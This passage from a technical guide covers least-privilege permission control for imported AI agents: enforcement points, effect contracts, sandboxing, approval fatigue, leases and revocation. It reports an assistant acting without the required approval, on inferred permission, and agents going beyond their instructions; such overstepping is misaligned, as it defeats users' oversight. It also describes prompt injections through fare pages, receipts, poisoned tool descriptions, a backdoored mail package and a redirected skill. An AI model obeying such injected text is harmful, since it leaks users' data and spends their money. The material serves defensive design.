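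The payments agent can avoid most of this problem by using an attenuated credential, which covers only this flight and at most $800, in place of its own authority. In a simulation by Dantuluri and Sundi, a compromised sub-agent could carry out all 8,100 possible actions with a shared credential, but only 1.5 on average with a narrowed one. The ratio means little, because 8,100 is the size of the simulated system and 1.5 is the size of the delegated task. The useful result is that the number of actions a narrowed credential allows doesn't grow when the company adds more tools.

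Under the Android rule, an app keeps its permissions when it receives a reply. Felt and colleagues exempted replies because they considered attacks through them uncommon and because many apps would otherwise stop working. Beer Cloud, for instance, would lose access to the user's location as soon as the scanner replied. The exemption matters more for AI agents than for phones, because an agent can easily mistake part of a reply for an instruction. But if the company extended the rule to replies, the orchestrator would lose most of its permissions after reading its first fare. The company can instead reduce the risk of such mistakes by having the travel agent reply through the form.

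Acting with the requester's authority doesn't prevent collusion either, because an agent can still pass on data that it obtained legitimately for its own task. If the company imported the expenses agent, it would have to keep the travel agent from receiving the receipts, either in a message or through a shared folder. This restriction would cause the company little inconvenience, since the travel agent doesn't need old receipts to book a flight.

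## Checking each action against the grant

The travel agent's narrow grant protects the company only if something checks each attempted action against it before the action takes effect. Suppose a fare page contains an instruction for booking agents to send the traveller's itinerary to a stranger's address for "visa pre-clearance". The travel agent has no mail tool and can message only the orchestrator, but the airline's booking tool has an optional field for an extra address to receive the itinerary. The agent follows the instruction and enters the stranger's address in that field.

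### One call from proposal to record

1. The agent's model proposes a call to the booking tool. The arguments are the flight, a price of $740, the passenger's name and the stranger's address. So far this is only structured text.
2. The software that runs the agent passes the proposal and the agent's credential to the enforcement point.
3. The enforcement point verifies the credential, then works out what the call could do. It could commit the company to $740, give the passenger's name to the airline, send the itinerary to the employee and send it to the stranger.
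4. It compares these effects with the grant, which covers the first three but not the fourth. It refuses the whole call, so the airline receives nothing and the ledger reserves no money.
5. It returns an error with the reason, and the agent can try again without the extra address.
6. It records the attempt.

If the second attempt passes, the ledger reserves $740. The enforcement point then attaches the company's real credential for the airline, forwards the call, and records the airline's response.

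The record has to contain enough to reconstruct what happened. Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call by seven items: the chain of people and agents behind it, the operation, the target, the arguments, the delegated scope, the time and session, and evidence of where the content came from. For the refused booking, the chain would run from the employee through the orchestrator to the travel agent, and the evidence would point to the fare page. The company could then block that page for its other agents. If the record held only a credential and a time, the attack would look like an ordinary failed booking. The evidence about the page is the hardest item to get because the company has to track what the agent reads, which it can't do on a supplier's servers.

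### Why the check sits outside the model

Checking the address against a list in code is safer than writing "never send itineraries to strangers" in the travel agent's prompt. The model that reads this instruction also reads the fare page, where an attacker could claim that the address belongs to the border authorities. The code doesn't read the page, so the claim can't affect the check. Wei and Xiong want the host to treat the model like a talented but corruptible employee whose proposals someone else always checks.

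A check outside the agent can still use its own model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a second model that decides whether the company's coding agent may take an action. This classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, because the agent might argue that the user had already approved the action, and removes tool results, because they may contain injected instructions. Including both made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. But without them, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a query or made it up.

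### Where to put the check

The same rule can catch a call in one place and miss it in another.

| Placement | What it can check | What it can miss | The stranger's address |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent runtime, the software that runs the model in a loop | Proposed calls, together with the user's request and the plan | Actions by scripts the agent starts; anything a remote agent does on its supplier's servers | Caught, if the company controls the runtime |
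| Tool gateway, which relays calls to tools | The name and arguments of every call sent through it | Direct web requests and shell commands; what a tool does after it accepts a call | Caught, if a rule covers that field |
| Service, such as the airline | Every request that reaches the service, by any route | The limits of the task, unless the credential carries them; actions on other services | Missed, unless the credential limits the recipients |
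| Operating-system sandbox | Files, programs and network connections | Harmful content sent to a permitted destination | Missed, because the agent may contact the airline |

*SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for personal agents whose runtime pauses before high-risk operations until the user authorises them. Checking in the runtime is convenient because it has the most context, but it's a poor place for the only check on an imported agent, since the supplier may have written the runtime.

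A gateway and a sandbox each cover much of what the other misses. The company can run the travel package in a sandbox whose only network connection leads to the gateway. If a script then tries to contact a website directly, the connection fails. Everything that leaves the sandbox passes through the gateway, which can inspect the arguments.

With a remote travel agent, the company has to rely on checking the messages its own agents exchange with that agent and the calls its own agents make as a result. Wei and Xiong treat the message checks as a separate class of enforcement point.

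### Permissions and effects

A rule that allows an agent to use the booking tool doesn't specify who may receive the itinerary. In Wei and Xiong's example, an assistant should send one expense summary to Alice, the user's manager, but one of the receipts contains the words "also copy finance-bob". A general permission to send mail would allow the assistant to send the summary to both recipients.

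In Wei and Xiong's model, the grant lists effects instead. An effect consists of an action, the resource it concerns, any recipients and, where relevant, an amount. For a proposed call c, an effect contract gives a set κ(c) containing every effect the call could have, including effects on third parties. If S is the expense summary, the contracts for the two messages are:

κ(send mail to Alice) = {disclose S to Alice}

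κ(send mail to Bob) = {disclose S to Bob}

The enforcement point allows a call only if the grant's set of effects, C, contains everything in κ(c):

κ(c) ⊆ C

The grant permits only the disclosure to Alice, so the message to Bob fails this test even if the assistant's model doesn't recognise the attack.

This depends on a contract that accounts for a call's arguments. Some services will certify only that their mail tool can disclose a message to anyone. A grant that allows disclosure only to Alice doesn't cover that, so the enforcement point refuses even a legitimate message to Alice. It also refuses any call without a known contract. These defaults are safe, but agents will be unable to do a lot of ordinary work until many services publish detailed contracts.

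In the meantime, rules about arguments, such as Progent's, can give a host part of the benefit. The company could require the booking tool's extra address field to be empty, which works because the field's purpose is obvious. A "special requests" field would be harder to control, since the agent could write "please email the itinerary to this address" and airline staff might do it. To be accurate, a contract would have to list any text in that field as a possible disclosure.

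### Why injected text can't widen the grant

Wei and Xiong prove that no text the agent reads can add to the effects the enforcement point permits. The proof is short:

1. Every permitted call satisfies κ(c) ⊆ C, so every effect it may have is in C.
2. Injected text can change the call that the agent proposes, including its arguments. But the enforcement point calculates κ from the call it receives, so it checks the changed call.
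3. Injected text can't change C or the contracts. They reach the enforcement point as signed messages, and a web page that claims to grant permission has no valid signature.

The text can therefore influence which permitted effects happen, but it can't cause one that isn't permitted. This holds no matter how easily the model is fooled, which is the approach's main advantage over training a model to resist injections.

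The theorem covers only what the enforcement point permits. To show that nothing outside the grant happens at all, Wei and Xiong need two more assumptions. Contracts have to be true, meaning that a call's real effects are always among those listed, and every effect has to pass through an enforcement point. Then:

real effects of c ⊆ κ(c) ⊆ C

Both assumptions are hard to satisfy. When the host can't inspect a service, someone has to assemble its contract from manifests, code analysis, observed behaviour and comparisons between versions, and they may miss an effect. In Wei and Xiong's design, only the service's operator or an auditor it has authorised may sign the contract. For tools that come with the travel agent, the operator may be the supplier. A dishonest supplier could sign a contract that leaves out a disclosure, and the enforcement point would accept it. Because the design depends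 on honest signers, the company should write its own contracts for the supplier's tools, or at least have someone independent review them.

The second assumption is again complete mediation. If the fare-search tool has open internet access, it can send the itinerary to the stranger without the agent proposing anything. Wei and Xiong acknowledge both weaknesses and haven't measured their design in a deployed system.

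Even with perfect contracts, injected text can make the agent give up, repeat a permitted search or choose a bad flight. Loose grants also leave room for attack. If the user had allowed disclosure to either Alice or Bob, the receipt could have steered the summary to Bob. Wei and Xiong would therefore limit which sources may settle an open choice, so that the staff directory, but not a receipt, could determine who the manager is.

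### AgentBound's sandbox

More test results support the operating-system approach. AgentBound enforces its manifests with AgentBox, which runs each unmodified MCP server in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and network rules. The server starts with no privileges, and AgentBox adds only what the user has approved. AgentBox can make a folder read-only, and it limits network access by looking up the IP addresses of approved sites and blocking all others.

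Bühler and colleagues first wrote a server to steal a private login key. Without a sandbox, it read the key and sent it out. With only the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it. With the full sandbox, it couldn't read the key either.

They then tried 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. By their count, AgentBox stopped nine attacks, although it could stop one of these, which combined several methods, only in some forms. The nine included attacks by the fake Google Maps server described earlier and by a tool whose description changed after the third use, adding an instruction for the agent to look for keys in a configuration file.

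AgentBox missed five attacks. One used a server for telling the time, whose tool description contained an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency transfers through another account. The agent would make the transfer with a different, harmless tool, which would contact its usual service with the wrong recipient, so AgentBox had no forbidden connection to block. The same would be true if the travel agent sent the stranger's address to the airline. Another attack used SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in ordinary input. The server needed the database for its work, so AgentBox couldn't block access to it. Two more attacks only added instructions to the model's input, and the last exploited a flaw that involved no files, programs or connections.

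A host shouldn't expect the same rate of nine out of 14 elsewhere, because it depends on the mix of attacks in the collections. The researchers also wrote the manifests for ten of the servers by hand, and a tester approved the permissions. The tests therefore show what the sandbox can do with a good policy, but a careless user might approve a worse one.

The overhead is small. In the published measurements, the sandbox added about 90 to 430 milliseconds when a server started, then an average of 0.6 milliseconds per operation on a Mac and 0.29 on Linux.

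AgentBox installs the server's package before it applies the network rules, because the installation needs to download files. Until the rules apply, a malicious installation script could presumably send out whatever the container already holds. The company can avoid this by installing the travel package in advance, in a container that holds none of the company's files or keys. The sandbox also depends on Docker, and an attacker who found a flaw in that container software could escape.

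### Asking a person

An enforcement point can also pause a call until a person approves or denies it. Many products depend on this "human approval", but people are much less reliable at it than the term suggests.

The 93% approval rate for permission prompts mentioned earlier comes from Anthropic's March 2026 report on Claude Code. By August, the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the approved commands were probably safe, so these rates don't prove carelessness. A controlled experiment in the August report is better evidence of it. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

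The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only 6 that it allowed. If each command had needed approval from both, 89.6% would have been refused, so the human check would have added almost nothing.

Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and a weakness in the test probably favoured the classifier. The testers worked in an environment made for the study, where a deleted database would not have harmed them. People may take more care with their own files. Still, they would have to be much more careful to close a gap that large, and the decline over a session is what one would expect from people tired of clicking.

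Users also remove prompts themselves. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

#### Tiers and batches

One alternative is to divide calls into tiers. Claude Code's automatic mode lets read-only tools run without a check. It also lets the agent edit files within the project unchecked, because the user can review and undo those changes. Other actions go to a classifier. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user.

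In the March tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It let through 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. The last figure represents about nine misses, so it's imprecise. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly counted the user's request as consent. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

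Anthropic found a related problem when one agent delegates to another. To the sub-agent, the orchestrator's instruction looks like a user request, so almost anything the orchestrator asks for seems authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task when the orchestrator hands it over. It also checks the sub-agent's actions before the results go back, since a web page may have misled the sub-agent while it worked. If this second check finds a problem, the classifier only adds a warning to the results, which a misled orchestrator could ignore.

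The other alternative is to batch requests, so a person makes one decision about a whole plan. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of individual prompts. People evidently pay more attention to plans, but they may reject one because they dislike the approach, so the higher rate doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

| Method | What the person decides | Evidence | Main weakness |
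| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per-call approval | Every call that needs permission | Testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands | Attention falls as prompts accumulate |
| Tiered approval | Only the calls that other checks refer to them | The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands | A wrongly classified call never reaches a person |
| Batched requests | A plan or a group of permissions | Users rejected 39% of plans | A harmful step can hide in a long list |

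For the Lisbon trip, the company can combine tiers with a single batched question. Searches need no approval. Once the fares arrive, the employee sees the flight, total price, refund terms and everyone who will receive the itinerary, and makes one decision. Wei and Xiong would require fresh approval for irreversible effects such as spending and disclosure, with a prompt that shows the consequence and any less intrusive alternative.

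The enforcement point shouldn't prompt the employee about the stranger's address. The grant excludes that address, and an employee hurrying to book might well approve something labelled "visa pre-clearance".

### Permissions in five commercial agents

A company that imports a commercial agent often has to work with the permission settings the product offers. Michael and Roesner tried five such agents in May and June 2026 and found that most either constantly asked the user for permission or relied on an AI reviewer that the user could barely control.

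| Agent | How the user sets permissions | What happened in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Under "Needs approval", it sometimes approved an action without asking |
| Claude Cowork | Approval during the task | Frequent prompts |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approval for every action that a permission covers | No way to approve in advance |
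| ChatGPT, agent mode | None for its remote browser | It opened Gmail without the permission that chat mode requires |
| Codex | Approval by default, with an optional AI reviewer | The reviewer applied to all tools in a session or to none |

The first of these is the most troubling for a host. The researchers had selected "Needs approval", but Claude created an email draft without asking. A technical record in the browser marked the call as not requiring approval. When asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. A draft is harmless, but the setting's name suggests that a person approves every call. The researchers could only rule out unapproved calls by blocking the tool.

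All five products are closed, so Michael and Roesner could judge them only from the outside. The products have also changed since then. In late October, Anthropic began making automatic review the default in most Claude apps for individuals and teams. A host should therefore test what a setting does before relying on it and, where it can, apply its own limits at a gateway.

Research prototypes do better in one respect, since 12 of the 21 proposed systems in the same survey enforce their policies without leaving the decision to an AI model. But none of them comes with a proof that the enforcement code is correct. Michael and Roesner argue that such a proof would be worth the effort, because the enforcement code is a small part of an agent and the safety of the rest depends on it.

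### Official rules and current practice

The 2026 MCP specification gives gateways and servers a standard way to check credentials. According to Wei and Xiong, it treats tool servers as OAuth resource servers, which check a caller's token before they respond. The token check establishes whether a caller may use a server, but not who may receive an itinerary. Bühler and colleagues note that MCP leaves policy enforcement and user consent to the application that runs the agent. A company can therefore follow the specification without checking the arguments in the travel agent's tool calls.

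US agencies have begun to address the gap. Wei and Xiong cite a National Security Agency report on MCP that identifies authentication and authorisation as the protocol's open gaps. They also cite a concept paper from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that lists identification, authorisation, delegation and logging as open problems for software agents. A concept paper mostly sets out questions, so hosts can't yet use it as a finished standard.

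Companies are giving agents more freedom. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Of these, 70% said their organisations now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. When asked for their two main controls on AI, only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, making it the least popular answer. Guardrails, which are instructions and constraints built into the AI itself, were among the most popular answers, but they work only when the AI follows them.

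The survey also suggests that many companies overestimate how much of an agent's activity they can reconstruct afterwards. While 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, only 49% could see and audit every action an agent took. Illumio, a security company, published the survey (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*) and has a commercial interest in such findings.

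A different survey suggests that organisations are becoming more cautious. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 56% of organisations with autonomous agents allowed certain changes to live systems without human review, or planned to within a year, down from 75% a month earlier. A drop that large in one month may partly reflect a different set of respondents. Both surveys could also be right, since a company could have relaxed its rules over the past year but become warier of unreviewed changes to live systems.

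Checking an agent's authorisation when it acts seems to be uncommon. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* covers a survey by Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, in which 34.2% of respondents did this. The others relied on standing permissions, periodic reviews or inherited access. Just over 46% couldn't easily produce a complete record of one agent's activity over the previous 30 days, which roughly matches Illumio's result. The survey had only 202 respondents, and TechInformed notes that it was for Cequence, another security vendor. Even so, the respondents' answers seem inconsistent, since 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% set up their agents with least privilege.

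## Expiry, updates and withdrawal of permissions

Once the employee has a ticket to Lisbon, the travel agent no longer needs permission to book one. Unless the company revokes it, the permission stays valid, and an instruction on the next fare page the agent reads could make the agent use it. A grant is minimal only for a particular task and version of the agent, so the company has to end it when the task is over and review it when the supplier changes the agent.

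Research has mostly neglected the expiry, updating and withdrawal of permissions. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 72 of 435 works dealt with authority. Those 72 offered ways to grant and check permissions, but almost no ways to withdraw them while an agent is running or let them expire with age.

### How permissions accumulate

*When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined eight coding agents and found that approvals from one task can remain in force in later tasks and sessions. How much an old approval allows depends on what the agent saves. OpenCode saves the exact command that the user approved, Codex saves the beginning of the command, and Goose saves only the tool's name. A Goose user who approves one harmless use of a tool may therefore also be approving very different uses of it later.

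Zhang and colleagues ran 508 AgentDojo attacks with and without approvals saved from earlier tasks. The saved approvals raised the attack success rate by up to 35.1 percentage points. The researchers chose earlier tasks that would produce the approvals the attacks needed, so an ordinary user's history would probably raise the rate by less.

Permissions also build up when people extend an agent. Nordic APIs' *How to Manage Privilege Drift in Multi-Agent Systems* describes a hypothetical audit agent that starts with permission to read finance data, read cloud costs and write a summary. Over three months, its developers add access to pay data, a tax filing service and outgoing email. Each addition has a good reason, but together they let the agent email everyone's salary to an outsider.

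### Leases

Because a lease ends automatically, nobody has to remember to withdraw it. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, every permission above the baseline is a lease, with a maximum length of:

maximum lease = L / w

Here w is the permission's weight on the scale used earlier, and the host chooses L. With L = 60 minutes, an agent can hold a read permission (weight 1) for up to 60 minutes, a write permission (weight 3) for up to 20, and an administrative permission (weight 9) for just under 7.

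Authority returns to the baseline when the lease expires, the agent gives the permission back early, or the budget runs out. The lease expires whether or not the agent cooperates, but the credential has to stop working at the same time. GitHub's tokens for installed apps last an hour, so to enforce a 20-minute lease, a host needs to revoke the token early or keep it in a proxy that stops using it after 20 minutes.

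The travel agent's booking permission is a write permission, so it lasts 20 minutes from when the employee chooses a fare. Suppose the airline's site goes down and comes back after 25 minutes. The agent's next attempt to book fails, and it has to request the permission again. This is inconvenient, but the fare may have risen from $740 to $790 in the meantime. Although $790 is still within the limit, the employee agreed to $740, so the company should ask the employee again before it issues a new lease.

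How long a permission should last depends on what the agent is waiting for. An example policy from Suresh and Gao limits a payment permission to 30 seconds and one call. Thirty seconds is enough for a payment that is ready to go, but too short if a person still has to make a decision.

### What continues after a withdrawal

The company may also want to withdraw a permission before its lease ends, perhaps because the employee has cancelled the trip. The withdrawal takes time to reach every service, and a fast agent can take many actions in that time. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) simulates an agent that makes 100 calls a second with a credential that lasts 60 seconds.

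| How the host ends access | Maximum calls after withdrawal | In the simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait for the credential to expire | Speed × lifetime | 6,000 |
| Check the credential's status periodically | Speed × (network delay + checking delay) | 2,400 |
| Send out a notice immediately | Speed × network delay | 500 |
| Limit the number of uses | The limit | 50 |

The simulation mostly confirms the arithmetic, but the comparison shows that only the limit on uses works equally well for fast and slow agents. A host should combine this limit with a lease, since a slow agent could otherwise keep a permission for months. The travel agent is allowed only one booking, so a late withdrawal can let through at most one unwanted ticket.

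Services often cache (temporarily store) the result of a credential check to save time, so they may accept a withdrawn credential until the cached result expires. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) recommends limiting how long a service may rely on a cached result, and refusing high-consequence actions when it can't get a fresh one. Like the spending ledger, this rule would stop bookings but not searches during a network failure.

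Requests already under way are harder to stop. Suppose the travel agent has put a seat on hold and queued a request to turn the hold into a ticket. The company then cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the agent's process end. The ticket may still be issued, because the queue accepted the request earlier and nothing checks the token again. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a similar case and points out that cancelling a task under MCP or A2A is only a request and doesn't prove that the work has stopped.

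The proposed remedy is a fence at every service that could still complete the action. The service refuses anything new that depends on the withdrawn grant and accounts for what it had already accepted. If a service can't show that it has done this, the host records the outcome as indeterminate rather than assuming success. In a small test without real outside services, three runs that relied on cancellation or withdrawal alone let a late action through, while both runs that added a fence to the withdrawal stopped it.

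The company can't make an airline reject bookings for a cancelled task, but its own payments agent can refuse to pay for them. If the payment has already gone through, the company needs a refund.

Withdrawing a permission doesn't remove what an agent has already read, which stays in the agent's context and perhaps in its memory files. The company can delete both on its own machines. It can't check what a supplier has kept on the supplier's servers, so it should replace any passwords or keys the agent has read.

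### A mail tool that turned harmful

A supplier can also change an agent or tool after the host has approved it. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) calls it a "rug pull" when a trusted server changes its behaviour after the initial audit.

The security company Koi found malicious code in postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send mail through the email service Postmark. The package worked properly for 15 versions, and developers recommended it to their teams. Version 1.0.16 added a single line that secretly copied every outgoing email to the developer's server. Postmark gave the same account and said the package had impersonated the company.

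Koi estimated that the package leaked 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. This is a rough guess because it assumes that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. Koi also has a commercial interest, since it sells protection against such packages. When Koi contacted the developer, who then deleted the package from npm, the public registry that distributed it, the copies people had already installed were not removed.

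A company that had kept its approved version and read the changes before updating would have had only one new line to check. An inspection at import would have found nothing wrong with the early versions. Comparing permissions wouldn't have helped either, because the tool already had permission to send mail. The request passing through a gateway would have listed only the recipient the agent chose, because the tool added the hidden recipient afterwards.

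Skills have the same weakness. According to Li and colleagues, a user approves a skill once, and that approval covers everything the skill does in all future sessions. The approval is tied to the skill's identity, not to a particular version, so it still applies if the publisher or an attacker changes the content. Removing a skill from a marketplace doesn't delete installed copies. In the July 2026 campaign described earlier, the platforms removed the malicious listings within twelve hours of notification, but copies remained on users' machines and in other repositories.

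### Pinning a version and comparing it with the next

A host can prevent unnoticed changes by pinning, which means recording a hash of the approved files and refusing to load any with a different hash. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) recommends pinning the tool definitions an MCP server sends, and asking for the user's consent again if they change. Under MCP, the user's consent is tied to a tool's name, so a server can keep the name and change everything else.

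Such changes are common. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared versions of 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry. About half had changed their descriptions, packages or addresses, and 4.2% had moved to a different host under the same name. Many of these moves may just be changes of hosting provider, but a client that checks only the name wouldn't detect a malicious move. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so the company has to keep its own copies to compare.

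If the company asks someone to approve every change, that person may soon stop reading the requests. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, propose asking again only when the new definition might let the agent do more. If V(S) is the set of values that the old input schema S allows for security-relevant arguments, and S′ is the new schema, the old approval carries over only if:

V(S′) ⊆ V(S)

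By default, the rule treats every argument as security-relevant. An update to the Desktop Commander tool fails this test. In version 0.1.34, an agent could supply a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 also let it choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. All the old calls still worked, so the update was compatible, but a safety rule written for commands in one shell may not work in another.

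Ameur and colleagues counted how often different rules would have asked for approval across 604 releases of 39 servers.

| When the rule asks again | Requests |
| --- | --- |
| After any change to the tool's description or input schema | 2,004 |
| After any change to the input schema | 1,197 |
| When the new schema might allow more | 645 |
| When calls that used to work might fail | 617 |

The last rule triggers almost as many permission requests as the one before it, but often for the wrong changes. Of 580 compatible updates, 412 allowed something new, and this rule would have let them all through. At least 76 of those 412 affected an argument that carries real authority, such as the destination for data. Many of the 645 requests would still concern harmless changes. Current products don't seem to make even this check. Of eight clients and scanners, none was found to ask for permission again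 after an input schema widened, though the behaviour of two couldn't be determined.

Comparing schemas can't detect a change in behaviour that leaves the schema the same, as happened with postmark-mcp. Pinning the package would have caught that change, but pinning can miss instructions stored outside the package. Li and colleagues describe a June 2026 demonstration in which the research group Air Security published a skill that sent agents to a documentation page. After the skill had passed review, the group put malicious instructions on the page and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. The skill's files never changed, so their hash stayed the same.

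| Change | Comparing tool definitions | Pinning the package |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Desktop Commander's choice of shell | Caught | Caught |
| postmark-mcp's hidden recipient | Missed | Caught |
| Air Security's documentation page | Not applicable | Missed |

The company can close much of this gap by storing a reviewed copy of any instructions the travel package would otherwise fetch, and by pinning the package's software libraries to exact versions. Pinning also delays security fixes, so someone has to review updates promptly. If the agent runs on its supplier's servers, the company can pin the Agent Card but not the code.

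### When an agent in a chain loses its grant

Suppose the travel agent has delegated some of its authority to a currency agent, which converts fares into dollars. If the company withdraws the travel agent's grant, the currency agent should normally lose that authority too. But if an expenses agent has independently delegated the same authority to the currency agent, the currency agent should keep it.

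Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a rule for such cases. Let G be a graph with an arrow for each delegation, and let reach(G) be the set of agents that the host has authorised directly or through a chain of delegations. If the host withdraws delegation e, the agents that lose their authority are:

reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

These are the agents for which every chain included e. The rule assumes that one remaining chain is enough, so a permission that needs two approvals requires a different rule.

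Simpler methods can withdraw too many permissions or too few. If the company cancels everything below the travel agent, it interrupts the currency agent's work on expenses. If it cancels only agents in its own system, it may miss a sub-agent on the supplier's servers. In tests with LangGraph workflows, Liu and colleagues found 320 cases in which a shared agent still had authority from another parent, and cancelling everything below the withdrawn delegation would have cut off the shared agent in all of them.

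The company also has to check simultaneous withdrawals together. If the travel and expenses agents both lose their grants and the company checks each withdrawal separately, the currency agent would seem to still have authority from whichever of the two isn't being checked.

VERA determines which agents should lose authority but doesn't communicate that decision. In AgentCap, the gateway checks for withdrawal when a sub-agent next makes a call. It traces the token back to the original grant and refuses the call if any delegation along the way has been withdrawn. Withdrawal is harder with macaroons and Biscuit, because agents can pass on narrower tokens without contacting the issuer. Parakhin cites the OpenID Foundation's view that revocation across such chains is "largely unsolved". The company should therefore set these tokens to expire within minutes, a limit that no recipient can remove.

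A shared agent may also have unfinished work from the withdrawn grant. Zhu and Wang would let that work continue only after an explicit switch to another grant that covers it by itself. Without this step, the currency agent might finish a task for the cancelled trip using authority from the expenses agent.

### What usage records can justify

Records of past leases can help a host revise the baseline. In the elastic model, an audit proposes adding a permission to the baseline if an agent has leased it in at least θ of its last n tasks, and removing baseline permissions that the agent hasn't used for a while. There may be a lot to remove, since *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's analysis of several cloud platforms in which identities used only 1% of their permissions.

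With θ = 8 and n = 10, a travel agent that booked tickets in nine of its last ten tasks would qualify for a permanent booking permission. The company should refuse to grant it, because frequent use shows only that the agent needs the permission during tasks. Between tasks, no employee has chosen a fare, so any booking would be a mistake or an attack. The agent also influences its own record, because it decides how often to request a permission.

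Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa would check each proposal against the ceiling and a separate policy on what an agent may hold permanently, then leave the decision to the owner. The owner should review the whole resulting baseline, since the audit agent's six permissions each looked reasonable on their own. A rarely used permission may still be needed. A travel agent might cancel only one booking a year, so the company could remove the cancellation permission from the baseline but leave it in the envelope.

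### The travel agent's new version

A month after the Lisbon trip, the supplier releases a new version of the travel agent. Its manifest asks to read mail, supposedly to find loyalty numbers. The company should take these steps:

1. Keep using the pinned version, and give the new one no credentials.
2. Compare the new manifest with what the company approved. The old manifest also listed mail, so comparing the two manifests would show no increase, even though the company had struck that permission out.
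3. Refuse the mail permission. It lies outside the envelope and would complete a combination that the ceiling forbids, so the issuer shouldn't offer it as a lease or ask the employee to approve it.
4. Offer the loyalty number as a separate field, which the employee can fill in.
5. Read the code changes and repeat the import tests, including for permissions that haven't changed.
6. If the new version works without mail and passes the tests, record its hash and approve it with the same envelope. Then revoke the old version's credentials and delete its saved approvals.

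If the new version won't run without access to mail, the company can keep the old one while it remains safe, or find another supplier. The supplier of a remote agent might switch versions without asking. The company can still refuse to provide a mail credential, and it should stop sending the agent tasks until it has reviewed the change.
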